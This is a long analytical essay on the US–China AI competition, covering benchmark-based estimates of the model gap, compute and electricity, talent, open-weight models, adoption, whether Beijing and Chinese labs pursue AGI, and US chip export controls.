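Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the gap using an index that combines many benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. Each model gets one capability score, *C*, while each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The model's predicted score on a benchmark is then:

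1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

If *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. A steep slope means a small difference in capability changes the score a lot. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the available results, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

In Epoch's comparison, the best Chinese model trailed American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap is roughly the time since American models reached the level of the best Chinese one. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

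The choice of tests matters a lot, as the results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show. Within a day of its release, K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for coding web pages, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Using an Artificial Analysis index that gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. A preliminary score using Epoch's method put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed an American model that was seven months old.

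All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese one is now. The 11 months that scaling01 gives for Mythos Preview is instead an estimate of how long China will need to reach the current American level. This estimate is a forecast, but it is more useful to a government that wants to know how long a lead will last.

Officials and commentators give very different estimates of the American lead. David Sacks has put it at six to nine months, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Huang was presumably exaggerating, and the remark suits a company that wants permission to sell more chips to China. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution also gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In April 2026, The Cipher Brief put the lead at two to three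 months, well below Epoch's estimate, without explaining how it measured the gap.

Some reports say the gap has nearly disappeared. Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed" and put the lead of Anthropic's top model at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A lead of that size can still amount to seven months. If one model scores 95 out of 100 on a test and another scores 97.5, their scores differ by less than 3%, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes and may take half a year to catch up.

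By late 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Part of this difference comes from a change in the tests, so it isn't directly comparable with the July scores. The article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between two other recent models, and says the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

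ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that American companies have not yet released, since Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The size of the adjustment is one writer's judgement, but increasing the estimate seems right.

### Compute and electricity

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's output would provide roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. The lead is not purely American, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures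 Nvidia's chips.

Huawei also depends on fast memory that China can't yet make in large enough quantities. Chinese memory went into about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and the rest needed stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. China's memory production is growing, but Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

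Other estimates of the American lead in compute range from seven to 50 times, mainly because they count different things. Wang's figure of seven compares the two countries' total capacity. The 80,000 Hours figure of about 50 compares new production. ChinaTalk's figure of 16 compares the compute that top laboratories can use, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, so comparing domestic production makes China look weaker than it currently is. That comparison is still a good guide to what China could do if it lost access to foreign chips.

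The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates from past trends that having 16 times the compute gives a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Each quadrupling of compute adds the same lead, so four times the compute gives half as much, or 6.5 months. The institute thinks Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months through distillation, roughly what they would gain by quadrupling their compute. That would explain why a huge gap in compute produces a fairly small gap in models, although there is little direct evidence for the distillation estimate.

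Individual data centres give a more concrete comparison. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to calculate how much heat it could remove, then used this to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three were already operating. They used Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

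Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. The comparison doesn't cover the many smaller sites in either country, but Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The site may reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then.

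Money is another constraint. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

China's great advantage is electricity. It generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 31.7% of the world total and more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. If all four buildings at Horinger ran at full capacity for a year, their computers would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours, less than 0.03% of China's 2023 output. China could power many more such sites if it had the chips. But Chinese chips are less efficient, which offsets some of this advantage. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power.

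Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that China generates less per person than the United States. The per-person figure matters less than it seems, because a data centre needs spare power at its own site rather than a high national average. If China solves its chip problem, abundant electricity could become a large advantage quite quickly.

### Talent

China educates many of the world's best AI researchers, but the United States employs a large share of them. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the top researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number now stay there. Caixin Global reports that China also leads in publications, with 41% of top papers. Qian notes that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. A count of Chinese researchers by origin therefore includes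 many people who work for China's competitors.

Qian thinks worries about Chinese researchers going home are overdone. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute to test ideas. The retention figure is good evidence that few established researchers leave, but it doesn't cover students who might once have moved to the United States and now don't. Their absence would slowly weaken American laboratories without appearing in counts of researchers who leave.

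DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. That could mean it struggles to recruit, or that it uses a small team very well.

### Cost per task

Chinese models are often cheap or free, but China leads on cost only if they also complete tasks for less money. Companies usually quote a price per token (a fragment of text about the length of a short word), while customers want a finished task. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, plus the cost of correcting mistakes. A model with half the price per token costs 50% more if it needs three times as many tokens. scaling01 says that K3 still reasons less efficiently than the American models, so its price per token makes it look cheaper than it is.

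Prices are a poor guide to what it costs a company to run its models, since it may sell at a loss to win customers. Claims about training costs can also be misleading. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million, which caused a stock market panic in January 2025, covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

Efficiency is probably not a separate race. A laboratory with few chips has a strong incentive to save compute, but one with many chips can run more experiments and so may find more ways to save it. ChinaTalk cites the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to make software discoveries faster. American laboratories can also adopt the methods that Chinese ones publish. Low cost helps China win customers, but the frontier leader can probably match it.

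### Open-weight models and their American users

China's lead is clearer in open-weight models. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that in early 2026 developers uploaded more new models there adapted from Chinese models than from American ones. Graylin counts more than 180,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Commercial success has drawn other companies to release open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has begun releasing the weights of some of its best ones.

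A download count doesn't measure use. An automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of customers with it. The count also favours small models that many hobbyists can run. Few hobbyists could run K3, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. The weights are free, but a business needs a lot of expensive hardware to run K3 itself.

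American companies' use of Chinese models is better evidence of quality, because these companies could choose American models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Many customers evidently don't need the best model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whichever country made them, lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026.

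China's gains from this are less clear. An American company that runs Qwen on its own servers may pay Alibaba nothing. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and revenue pays for the compute for the next model. Giving models away can win users and set technical standards but leave a company with less money to compete at the frontier. American laboratories have lost many of these users despite having better models throughout, which suggests that the two races are partly separate.

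### Adoption by firms and people

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI. CSIS compares three surveys and finds it unclear whether China is ahead at all:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
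| McKinsey, March 2025 | Commercial use by surveyed organisations | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys disagree partly because they measured different things. The first survey counts a company as a user whether it has automated a whole department or has a few employees who write emails with a chatbot. It also found the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. McKinsey's regions include places outside the two countries. Microsoft bases its estimates largely on data from its own products and then adjusts for people who use others, which is difficult in China, where local services dominate.

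Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so China has 2.6 times as many despite its lower rate of use. The total matters to a company that wants customers or data. The rate is a better guide to how far a country has changed the way it works, though neither figure measures how much more people produce.

An American company that uses a Chinese model also counts towards American adoption, so China's success in open-weight models can help the United States in this race. The American lead in cloud computing helps too. CSIS says that low cloud adoption in China makes it harder for companies there to roll out and update AI systems. Obstacles of this kind are important in Ding's theory, and this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is years ahead.

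### Factory robots and self-driving taxis

The evidence for a Chinese lead is strongest in factories. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, about five times as many as the 393,700 in the United States. China also has far more factory workers, so its advantage per worker is much smaller, if it has one. Many of the robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but they show that Chinese factories can install and maintain automated equipment on a large scale, which will be useful if better software arrives.

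Chinese companies are also expanding self-driving taxi services quickly. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, about the number of paid rides that Google's sister company Waymo had reported that spring. Both have since grown, but these figures do not suggest that either country was far ahead. Ride counts also depend on how many cars a company can afford and how many cities let it operate, and they do not show how often remote staff have to help.

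In a Brookings commentary, Chan describes Waymo and Tesla as the widely recognised leaders in autonomous driving, but notes that Chinese carmakers are advancing faster than Detroit's. Waymo's position owes much to road tests that began in 2009, long before the current generation of language models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had some of the best models in the world for years without launching a robotaxi service.

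## Whether China is also pursuing AGI

Analysts disagree about whether China's government wants AGI, although they mostly rely on the same plans and speeches. Leading the world in factory robots does not rule it out. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) describes frontier research and diffusion as "two inseparable pillars" of a single strategy. Matt Sheehan and others think Beijing means roughly what it says and that its priority is putting existing AI to use. Chinese AI companies should be considered separately, because several of their leaders say openly that they want AGI, and in 2026 the companies raised far more money to pursue it.

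### The evidence that the state wants AGI

Jamestown, a research organisation in Washington, first cites institutional evidence. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the founding of Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which is tasked with building agents that have the core cognitive abilities of people. In May 2023 the city issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. These included pooling computing power from several clouds, creating open training data and "exploring new paths" through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through a robot or a simulated body. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions under the same name later that year. In April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme with five subfields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

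Jamestown also relies on Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2018 he urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs in theory. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. Jamestown argues that applications bring growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research frees China from foreign technology and may lead to AGI later.

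Parts of the Chinese state have clearly funded AGI research for years. Jamestown makes the stronger claim that AGI is a "top-priority project", which requires evidence of how AGI ranks against other goals. Calling the two pillars inseparable makes such evidence hard to find. If robots in a car factory count as progress towards AGI, no spending decision could show that Beijing ranks AGI below other goals.

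### Which documents mean AGI

Jamestown translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" throughout, but the American meaning fits some of the documents much better than others. It fits BIGAI well, since Zhu wants machines that think and choose tasks as people do. It also fits the part of Beijing's 2023 measures about the search for new paths, but much of the rest of the measures is about large models and their use in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Shanghai's programme is ambiguous, because a city can fund work on robots or scientific models without expecting either to match a human mind.

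The 2017 national plan is weaker evidence. Jamestown quotes a line about mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence", and another about AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on examples that a model hasn't seen before, which ordinary systems such as spam filters also have to do. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, says readers could safely take the Chinese term for "general artificial intelligence" to mean general-purpose AI in 2017. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018.

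Jamestown stretches the term "AGI" furthest in discussing 2025. In June of that year, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general large models", like those behind ChatGPT or DeepSeek's chatbot, and models for particular industries. Jamestown treats this order and the AI Plus targets for devices and agents as signs that AGI had become national policy, although AI Plus never mentions AGI.

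The 2026 Five-Year Plan is better evidence for Jamestown's case, though Jamestown could not have used it. Qian notes that the planners list 通用人工智能 separately from general-purpose large models, so the term probably refers to something beyond today's systems. She suggests that the idea may have reached them through scientists such as Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng thinks an AGI would have to sense its surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens, among people as well as objects. The plan's list of technologies to encourage closely matches what scientists like him had been proposing. Even so, the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change nearly everything.

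### The Wuhan experiment

Georgetown's CSET argues that American analysts overlook China's pursuit of AGI because they look only for giant language models. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" that would first supply AI to the city's industry and laboratories. In 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Zhu as chief scientist.

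The simulator is a three-dimensional virtual society of millions of simulated people whose values guide their behaviour. Its developers feed it data about real individuals, groups and public services so that officials can see the likely effects of a decision before they take it. Zhu has mentioned monitoring population flow as one use. The CSET team expects a cycle in which AI helps to run the city, learns from the people it deals with and gets better at the job, until it develops into AGI. They think Wuhan is a trial for the whole country.

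They define AGI much as Americans do. That definition fits Zhu's ambitions better than it fits the 2021 platform, which resembles ordinary diffusion. The city's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies by September 2024. The team describes plans and finished software, but no test in which the simulator made an AI more generally capable.

The computing centre is small by frontier standards. Its capacity in September 2024 was 400 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). An Nvidia H100 chip manages about one petaflop at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the centre's figure is for the same precision, it had the computing power of roughly 400 H100s, about a two-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. Zhu's approach, which has the slogan "small data, big tasks", is meant to need less computing power. Wuhan is therefore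 good evidence that state-backed scientists are looking for another route to AGI, but poor evidence that Beijing has committed large resources to the search.

### Money and chips

The argument that the Chinese state is not pushing for AGI rests largely on where China's resources go. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI as Silicon Valley understands it. In its staged debate from early 2025, ChinaTalk points out that the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects after the Politburo first used the term in 2023. But those projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The same funding round covered the metaverse. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent about $300 million on dozens of small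 research projects.

A chip shortage caused by American export controls could explain why China has not done more to pursue AGI, but it would not explain why China scattered the chips it had. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters. They ended up in many small ones, which often stood partly idle.

Investment totals are harder to interpret, because low investment may only reflect Chinese investors' caution or lack of money, not the founders' goals. Sheehan found that Chinese AI companies had raised $5.7 billion in 2025 by early September, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

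These totals also went out of date quickly. In 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) in its first outside funding round, and Zhipu raised $5 billion in September. Each sum is about equal to Sheehan's figure for the entire Chinese industry. The big American companies still spend far more, but a lack of funds is no longer evidence that Chinese laboratories aren't serious.

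Little of DeepSeek's money came directly from the state. The national AI investment fund put in about 0.98 billion yuan, less than 2% of the round, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion. The state may have more influence than its stake suggests, since *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that investors expect the state to underwrite DeepSeek's long-term success.

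### What the company leaders say and do

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is the clearest example of a Chinese founder who wants AGI. In mid-2026 he told investors that AGI was the company's real long-term goal and dismissed many nearer opportunities as sesame seeds, according to a transcript that DeepSeek had not confirmed, quoted in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026). When DeepSeek's user numbers surged in early 2025, it did little to keep the new users or make money from them. It sets its prices to recover the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months, which Liang considers a reasonable profit. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (郑, 2026) reports that he also wants to cut the gap with American models to six months and then three, using a fraction of the compute.

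Liang's AGI goal is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because he gave up revenue for it and paid for almost 40% of the funding round. Still, talk of AGI suits DeepSeek, which is preparing to go public and has a valuation of around $71 billion. In June the company also said it hoped to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor.

Alibaba's Eddie Wu goes further in his statements. He told a developer conference in September 2025 that AGI would pave the way for artificial superintelligence, which could produce "super scientists" to work on unsolved problems, as *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* reports. He has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. His remarks leave no doubt about what the Chinese term means here. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and would profit if customers believed him. In November 2026 he said the company was training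 its next Qwen model on its own chips, which he presented as a basis for both revenue growth and better models, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

Zhipu has moved closest to the American idea of AI that builds AI. In September it said that about 60% of its $5 billion, or about $3 billion, would go to its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. It did not say how much of that was for self-training. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Zhipu was saying its next model should be "fully self-training". The model it released that month, GLM-5.3, was more conventional. Zhipu kept the previous base model and improved it mainly through further training.

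Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, shifted its message from applications towards AGI within a year. In January 2026 its senior AI researcher, Yao Shunyu, who had recently joined from OpenAI, told a Beijing conference about linking the company's assistant to users' chat histories, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*. By June Tencent's chief AI scientist wanted to build AGI, which Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) cited as a sign that Chinese companies were shifting away from applications. In November he called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

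Few speakers at the January conference expected to win the AI race. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's work on Qwen, saw less than a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake companies like OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He said serving customers used up most of his team's compute. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with America might be widening, but still wanted to "push AGI further for the world". A company that wants AGI may still use most of its compute to serve customers because it needs the income.

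Not every Chinese technology leader shares the goal of building AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has predicted that AGI will take until at least 2034. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says that China's focus is on using AI to solve practical problems. Brookings's article on China's several AI races said that Chinese developers seldom discuss AGI as a turning point in history, and named Liang and Wu as exceptions. By late 2026, there appeared to be more exceptions.

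### Robots, brains and self-training models

Many Chinese scientists doubt that a language model can reach AGI by reading more text. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes the alternative as a closed loop. Developers train a model on images and language to predict how the physical world behaves, then give it a robot body. If the model predicts that a cup will slide when the robot pushes it, but the cup falls over, developers use the error to train the model, and the robot tries again. Eddie Wu similarly argues that text contains only what people have already expressed, while the physical world keeps supplying new information.

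Brain-inspired research starts from neuroscience. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes building a virtual brain that processes information the way the brain does, then connecting it with human brains through brain-computer interfaces. Hannas and colleagues say Western developers of AGI models mostly disfavour such approaches.

If embodiment is necessary, AGI will probably arrive more slowly than American laboratories expect, because a robot can't repeat an experiment as fast as software can. China's factories would also matter more and its chip shortage less. Qian suspects this is part of the theory's appeal in China, just as American faith in compute suits a country with plenty of chips. But embodiment doesn't avoid the shortage altogether. Graylin's impression from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was that robots lack good software and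 training, the areas that limits on compute affect most.

Liang doesn't accept the embodied theory. He expects models to learn continually from their work, then help design their successors, and only after that enter the physical world as robots that do housework or care for the elderly. He told investors that models of the physical world and video generation were not on the main path to intelligence. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao had said in January that few people in China were willing to attempt continual learning because nobody knew whether it was possible. If Liang is right that continual learning comes next, that reluctance could hold Chinese laboratories back.

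Some Chinese companies already use their models to help develop AI, an approach that American laboratories would recognise. MiniMax had a version of its M2.7 model run a coding experiment for more than 100 rounds. In each round the model studied its failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. The company said the model could handle 30% to 50% of a research team's workflow, with people stepping in for critical decisions.

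In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a five-stage road map for recursive self-improvement. At first an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed, and by the last stage it keeps refining its methods of improvement. The researchers gave no dates but, like many of their American counterparts, thought the path was clearer in software than in robotics. Qian warns that companies also do this work without calling it AGI or self-improvement, because automating coding is useful anyway. Counting how often Chinese companies use either term can therefore make their work look less ambitious than it is.

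### AGI without superintelligence

Chinese companies may believe in AGI without sharing many Americans' expectation that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will follow it. jacquesthibs has the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". Graylin heard something similar in Shanghai, where laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several.

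Liang's remarks fit this description well. He expects models to develop their own successors, which is the first step of Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. But he suggests that AI might eventually make up 10% of the economy, a market too large for any company to keep to itself, and he expects to go on publishing DeepSeek's strongest models. Liang seems to want AGI very much but not to hold the single-race view, since someone who thought the first AGI would give its owner lasting dominance would be unlikely to let everyone download it.

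The description does not fit everyone. Eddie Wu talks about superintelligence in public, and Tang Jie had spoken of research on "superintelligence and superalignment" by early 2025. Founders' views could also change quickly if self-training began to work. Even a company that automates its research to save money would find out, perhaps before anyone else, how much automated research can improve its models.

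### What would separate the two readings

ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that a new tone in public statements, together with a radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, could signal a change in China's approach to AGI. More specific signs would help distinguish a state drive for AGI from a policy of spreading AI through the economy that also funds some AGI research.

| Sign | Seen by December 2026? |
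|---|---|
| The state concentrates chips in one large project | No |
| Leading laboratories become secretive | Little public sign |
| Beijing creates a dedicated national AGI budget | No public sign |
| Officials restrict open release of the best models | Under consideration, but releases continue |
| Top leaders treat AGI as urgent | Only faintly |
| Companies work on self-improving AI | Yes |

Chinese companies still train on separate clusters. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, and the state-owned China Telecom trained one on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*. In December MiniMax's founder gave his own new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of compute. DeepSeek would be an obvious choice if the state wanted to concentrate its chips, but Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI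 over profit* reports that Liang still calls compute the company's main bottleneck and plans to build large clusters of his own. The Five-Year Plan does promote pooling, but mainly so that many organisations can share capacity, not to reserve it for one enormous model. American laboratories also train on separate clusters, so looking for pooled chips can reveal a state-run project but not a race between companies.

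*Two Loops* (Luong 2026) found in March that openness was the norm among Chinese laboratories, and it still is. In November China Telecom livestreamed the control screens of a training run for three days, and on 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Huawei's chips. A secret project could exist alongside the open ones, but it would have to compete with them for scarce chips and researchers.

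The pattern of funding is also evidence against a national AGI project. China's main science foundation funds AGI research, including work on simulations like the one in Wuhan, through ordinary grants. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan AI programme, announced in January 2025, is much larger, but it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing.

Limits on open release would be especially informative, because China would have to give up some of the foreign users its models have won. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their models, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering restrictions on foreign access to the most capable models. Alibaba and DeepSeek were still committed to open-weight models in August, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost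 benchmark*. Draft export controls followed in October. A ban on releasing the strongest models would suggest that Beijing saw them as strategic assets, but it might have nothing to do with AGI, since a government could just want to keep hacking tools away from its rivals.

The Chinese leadership's tone has changed a little. In November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* carried an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But a government can take superintelligence seriously without wanting to build it first, and one that feared losing control of it might prefer that nobody built it.

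## How the two views shape chip controls, exports and regulation

A government that expects AGI within a few years has a much stronger reason to keep advanced chips from its rival than one that expects decades of ordinary competition. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or plateau. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) favoured selling chips to China because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall. METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before and, by the same reasoning, this strengthens the case for tighter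 controls.

The two views lead to different advice on several other decisions, though they agree on some:

| Decision | If the first AGI wins everything | If countries compete for users and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for China | Refuse | Sell, so that Chinese companies stay dependent |
| Chipmaking tools for China | Refuse | Refuse, since they would help Nvidia's competitors |
| Chips for other countries | Ration them and check who uses them | Sell as many as possible |
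| AI rules at home | Avoid delay, but guard the strongest models | Keep rules that build trust and drop those that slow adoption |
| Publishing model weights | Keep the best models secret | Publish, to win users |

Much of the disagreement over selling chips to China is about timing. Refusing to sell them hurts Chinese developers at once, while Chinese chipmakers need years to turn their new customers into better chips. If AGI arrives in 2028 and decides the contest, the United States benefits from refusing and avoids most of the drawbacks. If nothing decisive happens before 2040, it may have given up a large market and gained a strong competitor.

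People who see several AI races do not all favour selling chips. Kahl and Mitre count five races and still want strict controls. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) uses Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion to argue against chip controls, on the grounds that there is no finish line. But Ding's theory can also support controls, because it holds that spreading AI through the economy matters most, and a country short of chips will struggle to do that.

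### From the first controls to a worldwide rule

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the restrictions a year later. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the original cut-off was Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020.

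BIS justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, neither of which depends on AGI. But the historian Chris Miller, quoted by Brookings, says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts then thought that models improved mainly with more data, parameters and computing time. The controls are the best example of a belief about AI causing a policy, because they came before ChatGPT and American chip companies stood to lose money from them. Still, believing that more chips make better AI does not require believing that whoever builds AGI first wins everything.

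Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for China that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek used the H800 for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The 2023 update to the controls also covered the H800.

By January 2025 the Biden administration was also worried about chips outside China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Chinese companies were responsible for much of it. The administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries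 into three tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China stayed cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

A country racing to AGI would want to know where every large cluster is and who uses it, while a country competing for customers would hesitate to put India and Switzerland in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but left most of the underlying problem unaddressed for the next 18 months.

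### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could previously sell there. Sullivan told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, made the market-share argument that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

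The conditions on chip exports to China reflected both views. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted Chinese customers, but also wanted to make sure that China's computing capacity did not overtake America's. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter could send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, and could not delay American orders to do so. An American laboratory had to test samples, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The cap on sales served the second aim, since a company trying to dominate a market does not normally limit its sales there.

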